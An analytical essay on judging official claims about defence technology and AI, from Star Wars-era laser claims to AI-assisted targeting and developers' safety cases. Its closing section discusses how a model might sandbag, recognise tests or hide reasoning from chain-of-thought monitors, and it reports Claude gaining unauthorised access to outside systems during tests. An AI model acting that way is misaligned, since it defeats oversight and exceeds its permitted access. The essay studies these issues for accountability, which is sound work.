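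Woodruff sent neither correction, because the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send them. Batzel said that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller as a "technical optimist". He objected to the second letter because it asked Nitze for money outside the normal budget process. Woodruff instead made his case to Keyworth and Nitze in person. He spent two hours with Nitze in February 1985 but left him nothing in writing. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, had received a similar letter from Teller and never got a correction.

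That April, Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, on the laser. Wood's figures for energy and efficiency relied on test results the laboratory later found to be wrong. Woodruff, the head of the laboratory's weapons work, could not get a meeting with Casey, and he resigned from that post in October. The following spring, GAO (1986) described the laser as a research programme with many unresolved issues and reported that Livermore scientists had questioned the accuracy of some of their own data.

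The 1988 review found that most of the claims Woodruff objected to resembled the laboratory's official statements, including his own. About two weeks after drafting his first correction, he sent Keyworth a memorandum saying that two of the three disputed results were in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), a congressman had called the review misleading and biased, and Representative Pete Stark led a campaign to make the auditors retract it, but they refused.

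The resemblance between Teller's statements and the official ones shows that others shared his optimism, but not that he was right, because the auditors did not check whether the official statements were correct. George Miller, Woodruff's successor, told the auditors that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not. Teller defended his wording by saying that the laboratory had shown an X-ray laser was possible, so only engineering remained. That was true of the basic physics, but a reader in the White House would probably have taken his wording as a claim about a weapon, and that claim was overstated.

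The claim about the desk-sized device is less clear because Teller hedged it with "potentially", though a reader could easily remember the size and forget the hedge. Batzel pointed out that the letters contained many qualifiers and claimed nothing that broke the laws of physics. But the design was newer and much more powerful than Excalibur, and it had never been tried in a nuclear test. In 1986 Batzel told Congress that there were no data to support the claim.

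It is hard to show that the letters changed any decision. Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) nine months before the first one. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported on a 1987 memo in which Woodruff wrote that an earlier conversation between Teller and Reagan had probably been a major factor in the decision to start SDI, but this was his inference. Several recipients of the letters and briefings, including Keyworth, Nitze and McFarlane, told an Energy Department investigator that they had not felt misled, but this is weak evidence because people rarely admit to being fooled. It is more significant that Keyworth and Nitze heard Woodruff's side. McFarlane and Casey did not, and the review did not establish what either did with the claims.

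Woodruff's difficulties also show how few ways there were to correct a claim once it reached the White House. After the review came out, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

### Reykjavik, October 1986

At a summit in Iceland, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), a translation of the Soviet record, begins with Reagan's last offer. Neither country would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years. Both would halve their strategic weapons in the first five years and eliminate their ballistic missiles by the end of the second five, after which either could deploy defences.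 In discussion, the two men extended the elimination to all nuclear weapons.

The deal failed over the word "laboratory". Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI tests to laboratories during the ten years. Reagan wanted to carry out every test the treaty permitted, and the two governments disagreed about what it permitted.

Neither man's argument depended on how well SDI would work. Reagan compared it to a gas mask, a precaution in case somebody rebuilt nuclear missiles, and accepted that later leaders might find it too expensive to deploy. He also said he had promised the programme to the American people and that giving way would hurt him badly at home. Gorbachev replied that his colleagues would call him a fool if he let the United States test weapons in space while both countries destroyed their missiles. His scientists had already told him that decoys and multiple warheads could defeat SDI cheaply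 even if it worked, according to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006).

Reagan's promise was a costly signal of the kind Fearon describes. It made his commitment to SDI believable but also made the programme harder to trade away, and an oversold weapon can be a valuable bargaining chip only if the leader is free to give it up. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that two days after the summit, White House staff were drafting talking points that called SDI "our best hope of a safer world".

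The agreement might have collapsed even without the dispute over SDI. The American military objected afterwards that giving up ballistic missiles would require far more spending on conventional forces. On 30 October the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed a new position that would allow tests in the air and at sites on the ground, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms. This seems too strong, because the new position still ruled out space tests, which Gorbachev had refused to accept at Reykjavik. In November the American secretary of state, George Shultz, declined to discuss the new proposals, and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran soon weakened Reagan.

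### The test that was supposedly rigged

In August 1993 four unnamed former officials told the New York Times that the Pentagon had rigged the 1984 interceptor test to deceive Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they said the deception had helped to persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countering SDI. They said the false information had also reached Congress and helped to win more money for the programme, though one military officer said of the deception, "It wasn't designed to deceive Congress."

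The former officials said Caspar Weinberger, then the defence secretary, had approved the deception. The Independent quoted Weinberger calling the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd". He said the Soviets knew most of what the Americans were doing and could read most of their data. A retired general who had commanded the army's missile defence work insisted that the hit was genuine in The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* (1993).

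Weinberger was wrong about the deception. GAO found in its 1994 report that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits, and had dropped the plan before the third of the four tests. The Pentagon never told Congress about it. The general was right about the hit in the fourth test. The interceptor found the target with its own infrared sensor, without a homing beacon, and the collision destroyed the target without an explosive charge.

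The Pentagon had, however, made the target easier for the sensor to see. The auditors thought this was reasonable because engineers were unsure how the sensor would perform. But the Pentagon did not report the change to Congress, so members who heard about a successful hit did not learn that it had been made easier.

The plan produced no false hit for Moscow to react to. If the 1984 test influenced Soviet spending, a real success did so.

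### Did exaggeration move Moscow?

Some historians argue that SDI forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by confronting it with a technological race it could not win. On this view, exaggeration was useful because the threat could be effective even if the weapons didn't work. Soviet leaders did make SDI a central issue at the summits of 1985 and 1986. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has long felt that SDI played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Others think that the Soviet Union changed for internal reasons and SDI barely mattered, or that SDI delayed agreement.

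For years historians had little Soviet evidence to settle this. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that writing on SDI had relied almost exclusively on American sources. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructed Moscow's response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

Soviet leaders immediately condemned Reagan's March 1983 speech on missile defence. Even an imperfect defence could give them reason to fear. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 950. A defence that all 1,000 would have overwhelmed might stop 60% of the remaining 50, leaving 20 to get through. American intelligence analysts expected Soviet leaders to value their own defences for the same reason.

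But the speech had little immediate effect on Soviet weapons programmes. The commission that oversaw the defence industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned the American initiative. A panel of scientists and officials concluded that prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Podvig finds that the defence industry was using the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to win resources for its own projects. Few of the projects were new, and most never went beyond paper research. Podvig therefore thinks they are unlikely to have measurably strained the Soviet economy. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that deception about SDI cost Moscow tens of billions.

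Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for work on cheaper ways to defeat an American shield. The resulting plans included missiles whose engines burned for less time, missiles that rotated to spread a laser's heat, and better decoys. One design replaced a missile's second stage with up to ten separate ones, to give the defence more targets early in the flight. The government approved the plans in the summer of 1987. By that December, Gorbachev had effectively dropped his objections to SDI, and he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

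The disagreement is over why the Soviets gave way. Those who credit SDI can say it was because Reagan refused to, but in Podvig's account the Soviets had become confident that they could defeat the system cheaply. The timing of the countermeasure plans and the scientists' early scepticism both support Podvig's account. Podvig also found no sign that Moscow had considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. It wanted to reduce nuclear weapons in any case and saw the American programme as an obstacle.

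Kataev's papers are limited evidence because they come largely from the defence industry and cannot show everything that worried Gorbachev. Soviet participants have also given contradictory accounts, and they have a motive for saying that SDI never frightened them. Still, the evidence for delay is better than the evidence that exaggeration won concessions. SDI complicated the talks, and Podvig argues that it strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted an arms race.

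### What opponents react to

President Trump gave his 97% figure in October 2017, during a crisis over North Korea's missiles. North Korea had tested its first two intercontinental missiles in July and a nuclear bomb in September. If Trump hoped to discourage further tests, he failed. North Korea launched a larger missile seven weeks later.

The greater danger was that American leaders would believe the figure. Even if interceptors had a 97% chance of stopping a single missile, their chance of stopping all five missiles in an attack would be only about 86% (0.97⁵), assuming each interception was independent. But the United States did not attack North Korea, and no public evidence shows that the figure influenced a decision.

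Russia and China objected to Golden Dome before Trump gave it a success rate. Their joint statement of 8 May 2025 called the plan deeply destabilising and opposed placing interceptors in orbit. Trump promised a success rate close to 100% 12 days later. China's foreign ministry then urged the United States to abandon the project. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a matter for the United States and saying the two countries would need to resume talks on strategic stability.

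Russia and China's joint statement was likely a reaction to the aim in Trump's January order, which was to defend against major powers as well as smaller ones. Nobody had tested Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors, so the two countries could not have been reacting to what it could do. They could not have been reacting to the promised success rate either. New missiles take a decade or more to develop, so a cautious government has to plan for what a shield might become.

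Their protests are also cheap talk in Fearon's sense. Both governments have reasons to sound more alarmed than they are, for example to win sympathy abroad or justify weapons they already want. The weapons they build are better evidence of how alarmed they are, but much of that work predates Golden Dome. Under a programme begun in 1987, the Soviet Union twice flight-tested a gliding warhead in 1990 that was designed to evade missile defences. Russia tested the vehicle again in 2004 and presented it as part of its answer to the American defences of that time. China was also expanding its nuclear arsenal before 2025.

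In November 1984, the Soviet Union approved an aircraft-launched anti-satellite weapon two weeks after the second test of a similar American one. Its main response to SDI came more than two years after Reagan's speech, and it later let most of the expensive parts of that response lapse. One country's behaviour 40 years ago is weak evidence, but it suggests that the coming flight tests of the orbiting interceptors will influence Russian and Chinese weapons programmes more than any percentage an American president announces.

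## Checking what armed forces and agencies say about the AI they use

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), said that AI tools were helping American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He also said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

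Officials tend to say that AI makes decisions "smarter" and "faster" while people remain in charge. These are separate claims about accuracy, speed and control, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others. A log showing that staff now draw up target lists in minutes proves that the work is faster, but the lists could be less accurate than the old ones.

| Claim | What it leaves open | Evidence it needs |
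|---|---|---|
| The AI is accurate | Which errors the figure counts, and out of how many cases | A random sample from actual use, which people outside the development team check against independent information |
| It saves time | Whether the time includes checking and correcting the output | Measured time for the finished task, with and without the tool, and a comparison of quality |
| A human stays in charge | What the reviewer sees, and whether the reviewer can realistically refuse | Records of how long reviews took, what reviewers looked at and how often they said no |

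### Lavender's 90%

In +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system for identifying members of Palestinian armed groups in Gaza. They said the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People with high ratings became potential targets, and at its peak the system flagged 37,000 people. They also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample and found Lavender 90% accurate, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

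The 90% could mean that nine in ten of the people Lavender flagged were militants. In that case, it wrongly flagged 3,700 of the 37,000 people.

It could also mean that the system is right 90% of the time about everyone, so that it flags 90% of fighters and clears 90% of other people. This would be a much worse result, because fighters are a small part of the population. Among 2 million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters, the system would flag

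- 0.9 × 30,000 = 27,000 fighters
- 0.1 × 1,970,000 = 197,000 other people

Of these 224,000 people, 88% would not be fighters. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that Israeli military intelligence has a list of 47,653 people it considers active in the two groups' military wings. With that larger number of fighters, the share of non-fighters would still be 82%.

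The reporting supports the first reading. The officers said the sample consisted of several hundred targets that Lavender had already selected, so the check could measure only how many of those were right. The totals also support the first reading, since under the second Lavender would have produced six times as many names as the officers reported. The evidence therefore doesn't support quoting 88% as Lavender's error rate.

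The figure of 3,700 is not reliable either. If the sample was 300 people, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy rate would run from about 86% to 93%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people wrongly flagged. Uncertainty about what the checkers counted as correct is a bigger problem than sampling error. +972 Magazine describes the test in one place as identifying affiliation with Hamas and in another as identifying members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could count as a correct result under the first definition and an error under the second. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

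The threshold also changed. One officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings, who would have resembled known militants less closely. An accuracy check done before such a change can't show how accurate the targeting is afterward.

The total is another reason for doubt. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, Lavender had found 33,300 of them. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) gives American and Israeli pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas's military wing. The difference could be due to fighters from Islamic Jihad, to estimates that were too low, as the later list of 47,653 names suggests, or to a loose definition of "militant". According to The Guardian, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender also carried out the check.

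The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has not endorsed the 90% figure. In a written response to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

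The officers described a much weaker check. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, enough to make sure the target was a man. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the reports of decisions made in seconds are likely to be incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

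A directive shows only the army's instructions to analysts. To find out how analysts actually checked names, an investigator would need records of the reviews, including how long each took and how often analysts rejected a name. A longer check may have been possible. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten-hour days would have checked 37,000 names in 37 days. One of the officers defended the shorter check by saying that junior militants were not worth the time, which makes it a choice about how much error to accept.

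### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Centcom had prepared its strikes using the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose targets and manage operations. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Maven contained Anthropic's AI model Claude, which ranked targets by importance.

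Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times how the school became a target. It stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

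The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school site. Cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and commanders had not involved the teams in the planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

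A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people had longer than that to review each target because many of them worked at once and they had prepared targets beforehand. An investigator would need to know how long people actually spent reviewing the school.

Nothing in the officials' account suggests that software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, Cooper's claim about human authority was true at Minab, but having a human make the decision did not protect the school.

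Human reviewers remove only the errors they can notice. Suppose 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of the errors, so 1% of recommendations are still wrong after review. If half the errors come from a database that the reviewers also trust, they catch none of that half and nine in ten of the rest, and the error rate after review is 5% + 0.5% = 5.5%. The same kind of common-cause failure undermined the 97% claim for missile interceptors.

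The Pentagon has said the incident is under investigation and declined to comment further. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

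Palantir has a point about the data, because planners working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans for giving Maven outdated information. Military Times also reported that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. That accuracy is poor but has little bearing on Minab, because software that recognises every building in an image can still attach an outdated label to one.

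But the officials also said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know where this expectation came from. If somebody at Palantir or in the Pentagon had told the staff that Maven would do this, an overclaim may have contributed to the strike. If the staff assumed it, nobody had made the system's limits clear to them. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The function's value in a case like Minab would depend on whether it could find a note like the analyst's from 2019.

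United Nations investigators reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon's report was nearly complete months earlier, according to the officials. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished. Unnamed officials are the only source for what is known of the findings, and they may have their own reasons to blame the software or another office.

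Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. By that standard, the public has no evidence for Cooper's claim of "smarter decisions". American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, but neither that number nor the interception rates announced in the same war show whether the decisions were good. To support the claim, the Pentagon would have to publish the share of strikes that hit the wrong target and compare it with the share in earlier campaigns.

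### When people defer to AI

Experiments give some idea of how well people check a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more, partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

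Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these rates do not directly measure misplaced trust.

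Kahn and colleagues looked at right and wrong advice separately. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds, where people could have worked out the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%.

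These rates look low because they include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. The study also estimated that, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and members of the public about 18% of the time.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. These figures probably overstate distrust of AI. The cadet figure is based on 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if the study counted every easier round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), including rounds where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

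Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overruled it.

The cadets' results suggest that training can help, though the study does not prove that training caused the difference. Cadets also know more about AI than the public does, and the participants were volunteers looking at pictures, with no lives at stake.

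Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. An official who exaggerates a system's accuracy can therefore weaken the human check meant to catch its mistakes. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had been told, so training them to be more careful would not fully solve the problem if the description was false.

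The experiment could not test what may have happened at Minab, where some staff apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. Participants always answered before receiving advice, and none had to notice a problem that the machine had not flagged.

### A warning inside the US Army

Internal assessments can be much harsher than public statements about the same system. In 2025 the US Army was promoting its Next Generation Command and Control network as a way to give commanders better data faster. Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and other companies were building the first prototype. In October, Breaking Defense and Reuters reported on an internal Army memo from early September that rated the prototype a very high security risk. The memo warned that the Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure.

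The second of these faults also matters for claims of human control, because an army that cannot see what its users do has no record to show that a person reviewed a recommendation before acting on it.

The Army replied that the memo was part of its normal process for finding and fixing weaknesses, and said it had dealt with the problems. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies are compatible with the memo, which described an early version of the whole network, including other companies' applications. Prototypes are also expected to have faults, and a good reason to build one is to find them before soldiers depend on the system. But a company's assurance about its own part does not cover the whole network, and the best evidence of a repair would be a second assessment by the office that wrote the first.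 The Army kept using the prototype in exercises with one division and hired a team led by Lockheed Martin to build a version for another division.

### Minutes saved

Agencies often ask users to estimate how much time an AI tool saves, even though time is easier to measure than accuracy. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts text, summarises meetings and searches documents. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that users said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which the government presented as nearly two weeks a year per person.

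If anything, "nearly two weeks" is too low, since saving 26 minutes on each of about 220 working days comes to 95 hours, or roughly two and a half working weeks. But the 26-minute figure is based on people's impressions of how long their work would otherwise have taken. People who enjoy a tool may overestimate its benefits, and a quick draft can create work for the colleague who has to correct it.

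The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the assistant, with 1,000 licences, over roughly the same months. Its report, published in August 2025, found that most users were satisfied and that some writing tasks went faster, but it found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. In observed tasks, people using the assistant made slides faster but to a lower standard, and they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets. Few people took part in these tasks, so the results cannot disprove the reported saving of 26 minutes. Civil servants may have saved time on emails and spent it on work that the evaluation did not capture. The evidence supports the claim that users felt they saved time, but not the claim that departments could do the same work with fewer staff.

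In May 2025, after a pilot, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quoted a reviewer who said that AI had cut some scientific review tasks from three days to minutes. In June it launched Elsa, a tool built on Anthropic's Claude, for staff across the agency. In July CNN reported that employees found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries, but that it had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other such tools, could make things up. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said that he had not heard those particular concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa.

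Both accounts can be true of different tasks. Rearranging a document that the reviewer already knows takes little checking, while a summary of unfamiliar research may take a lot. Suppose a summary takes 60 minutes by hand and five with the tool, and checking its references takes another 40. The reviewer saves 15 minutes, although a demonstration would show 55. If one summary in ten has to be redone by hand, the average saving falls to nine minutes. A reviewer who skips the check saves 55 minutes, but the agency may then rely on a study that does not exist.

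The FDA kept Elsa, and in December 2025 it gave staff the option of using AI agents for more complicated work. It said more than 70% of employees had used Elsa voluntarily. That is good evidence that people find the tool useful for something, but only timed reviews that are also checked for errors could show whether it makes drug reviews faster without making them worse.

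## Judging a developer's argument that its safeguards are adequate

An agency that buys an AI tool can test it on its own work, but it cannot easily check whether the underlying model would help somebody make a biological weapon, or would act against its developer's intentions once people relied on it. The agency depends on the developer for that assessment, and the developer has to decide that a model is safe enough before releasing it.

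Developers have begun to publish their reasons for thinking their safeguards are adequate, some of them as safety cases, the structured arguments described earlier. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models, and a good one contains something like a safety case. Anthropic aims to publish a risk report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's guide to the company's safety rules. Outsiders can write risk reports too, as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

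### Four grounds for calling a model safe enough

A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a particular harm, that the model will not cause it, that safeguards would prevent it, or that monitoring would detect it. Most published arguments combine several of these.

| Ground | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the harm | Failure on hard, relevant tests, after testers have tried to get its best performance | Better tools around the model, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
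| The model will not do it | Good behaviour in situations the model cannot tell from real use | A model that recognises tests |
| Safeguards would stop it | Attacks by skilled testers who adapt, and proof that the safeguards are running | A weakness nobody tried, or traffic the safeguards do not cover |
| Monitoring would catch it | The share of known misbehaviour that monitors detect, and how quickly people respond | Misbehaviour the monitors do not recognise, or harm that happens first |

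Inability is the simplest argument while models are weak, but it gets harder to support as they improve, because a test that a model nearly always passes cannot show the limits of its abilities. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were that long.

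A model's inability to cause harm can also depend on the people around it. Outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026 and found that its claim that a model could not do the harm rested on assumed human oversight. This is a narrower claim than being unable to cause harm at all, and it fails if the company later stops checking, even if the model has not changed. The dependence on oversight also limits how far a developer can reuse a safety case, as researchers tried to do with this one in August 2026. A new model may do just as badly on the same tests but work with less supervision, so someone has to establish again that the oversight exists.

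Claims about safeguards need evidence that the safeguards are switched on. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Contractors may be less likely than the public to want a weapon, so the gap may have done no harm. Even the most careful test of the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed the gap, because such a test does not measure how many conversations are screened. If a filter screens 90% of dangerous requests and blocks 99% of those it screens, it blocks 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%, of all dangerous requests.

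Monitoring has a similar weakness, since an absence of known incidents is only reassuring if somebody has looked properly. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (session records) of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test set-up had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that this search missed some transcripts and that in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is good evidence about incidents of this kind, but the January incident was found seven months after it happened, too late for monitoring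 to prevent it.

### October 2025: a "very low" risk

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report of this kind, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means actions that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

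The report considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as leaving hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data for future models. Three general claims supported the conclusion. First, Opus 4 was unreliable at complex work, especially tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent action. Second, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on complex tasks, even when told to, so people would probably notice sabotage. Third, it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

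METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion and the first of its three claims, and mostly agreed with the other two. It listed nine minor and three significant objections, none of which METR thought serious enough to overturn the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant objections, and Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them.

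Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would struggle to keep a deceptive motive out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, because it would have to plan the concealment without writing any of the plan down. METR raised a significant objection, that a model could learn in training to leave such reasoning out without ever planning to hide it. This is more likely if training penalises suspicious reasoning, because a model can avoid the penalty by changing what it writes instead of its aims.

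METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's review gives no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but a reader of the finished report could not have checked the original assurance.

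METR was also unimpressed by one of the arguments for the third claim. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and the auditors had found the problem. METR thought this unsurprising, because the misbehaviour was common, easy to trigger and odd. The auditors' success is weak evidence that they would catch something rare or subtle. As with the imaginary jammer, a trial on one task was used to support a claim about a whole class of tasks.

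METR also asked Anthropic to say which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they came out differently. Including this would improve almost any safety case. Readers can ask any developer the same question, because tests do not support a conclusion that no plausible result would have changed.

### Early 2026: agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

In February 2026 Anthropic again put the risk at "very low but not negligible", this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed in a review published on 12 March, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for unwanted goals and behaviour. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

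METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This record was reasonable evidence for a reviewer in March, but Anthropic could not have had it when it released the model. The pilot report had left out most such evidence about Opus 4 so that the same analysis could also apply to later models.

No one knew of all the incidents at the time, either. The intrusion that Anthropic found in August 2026 had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened during a test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. But it shows that weeks may pass without a reported incident because people have not looked hard enough to find one.

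The second review, published in May, was harsher. It covered one section of a separate document, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That section assessed the risk that a model could do research and development (R&D) by itself and so speed up dangerous technology, including better AI. Anthropic rated this risk very low too. Most of its tests could no longer tell stronger models from weaker ones, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

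METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which changes the denominator by 6% in a sample of 16. More fundamentally, the argument treated full automation as the danger, although AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

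METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It had evidence from outside the section, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

A conclusion can therefore be right even when the argument for it is inadequate, so the two should be judged separately. Readers of Anthropic's report could not tell whether "very low" was an overclaim, because that depends on what evidence the company had in February. If the survey was the best it had, the claim went beyond the evidence, even though later evidence supported it. If it had better evidence and left it out, the claim was sound but the report supported it poorly.

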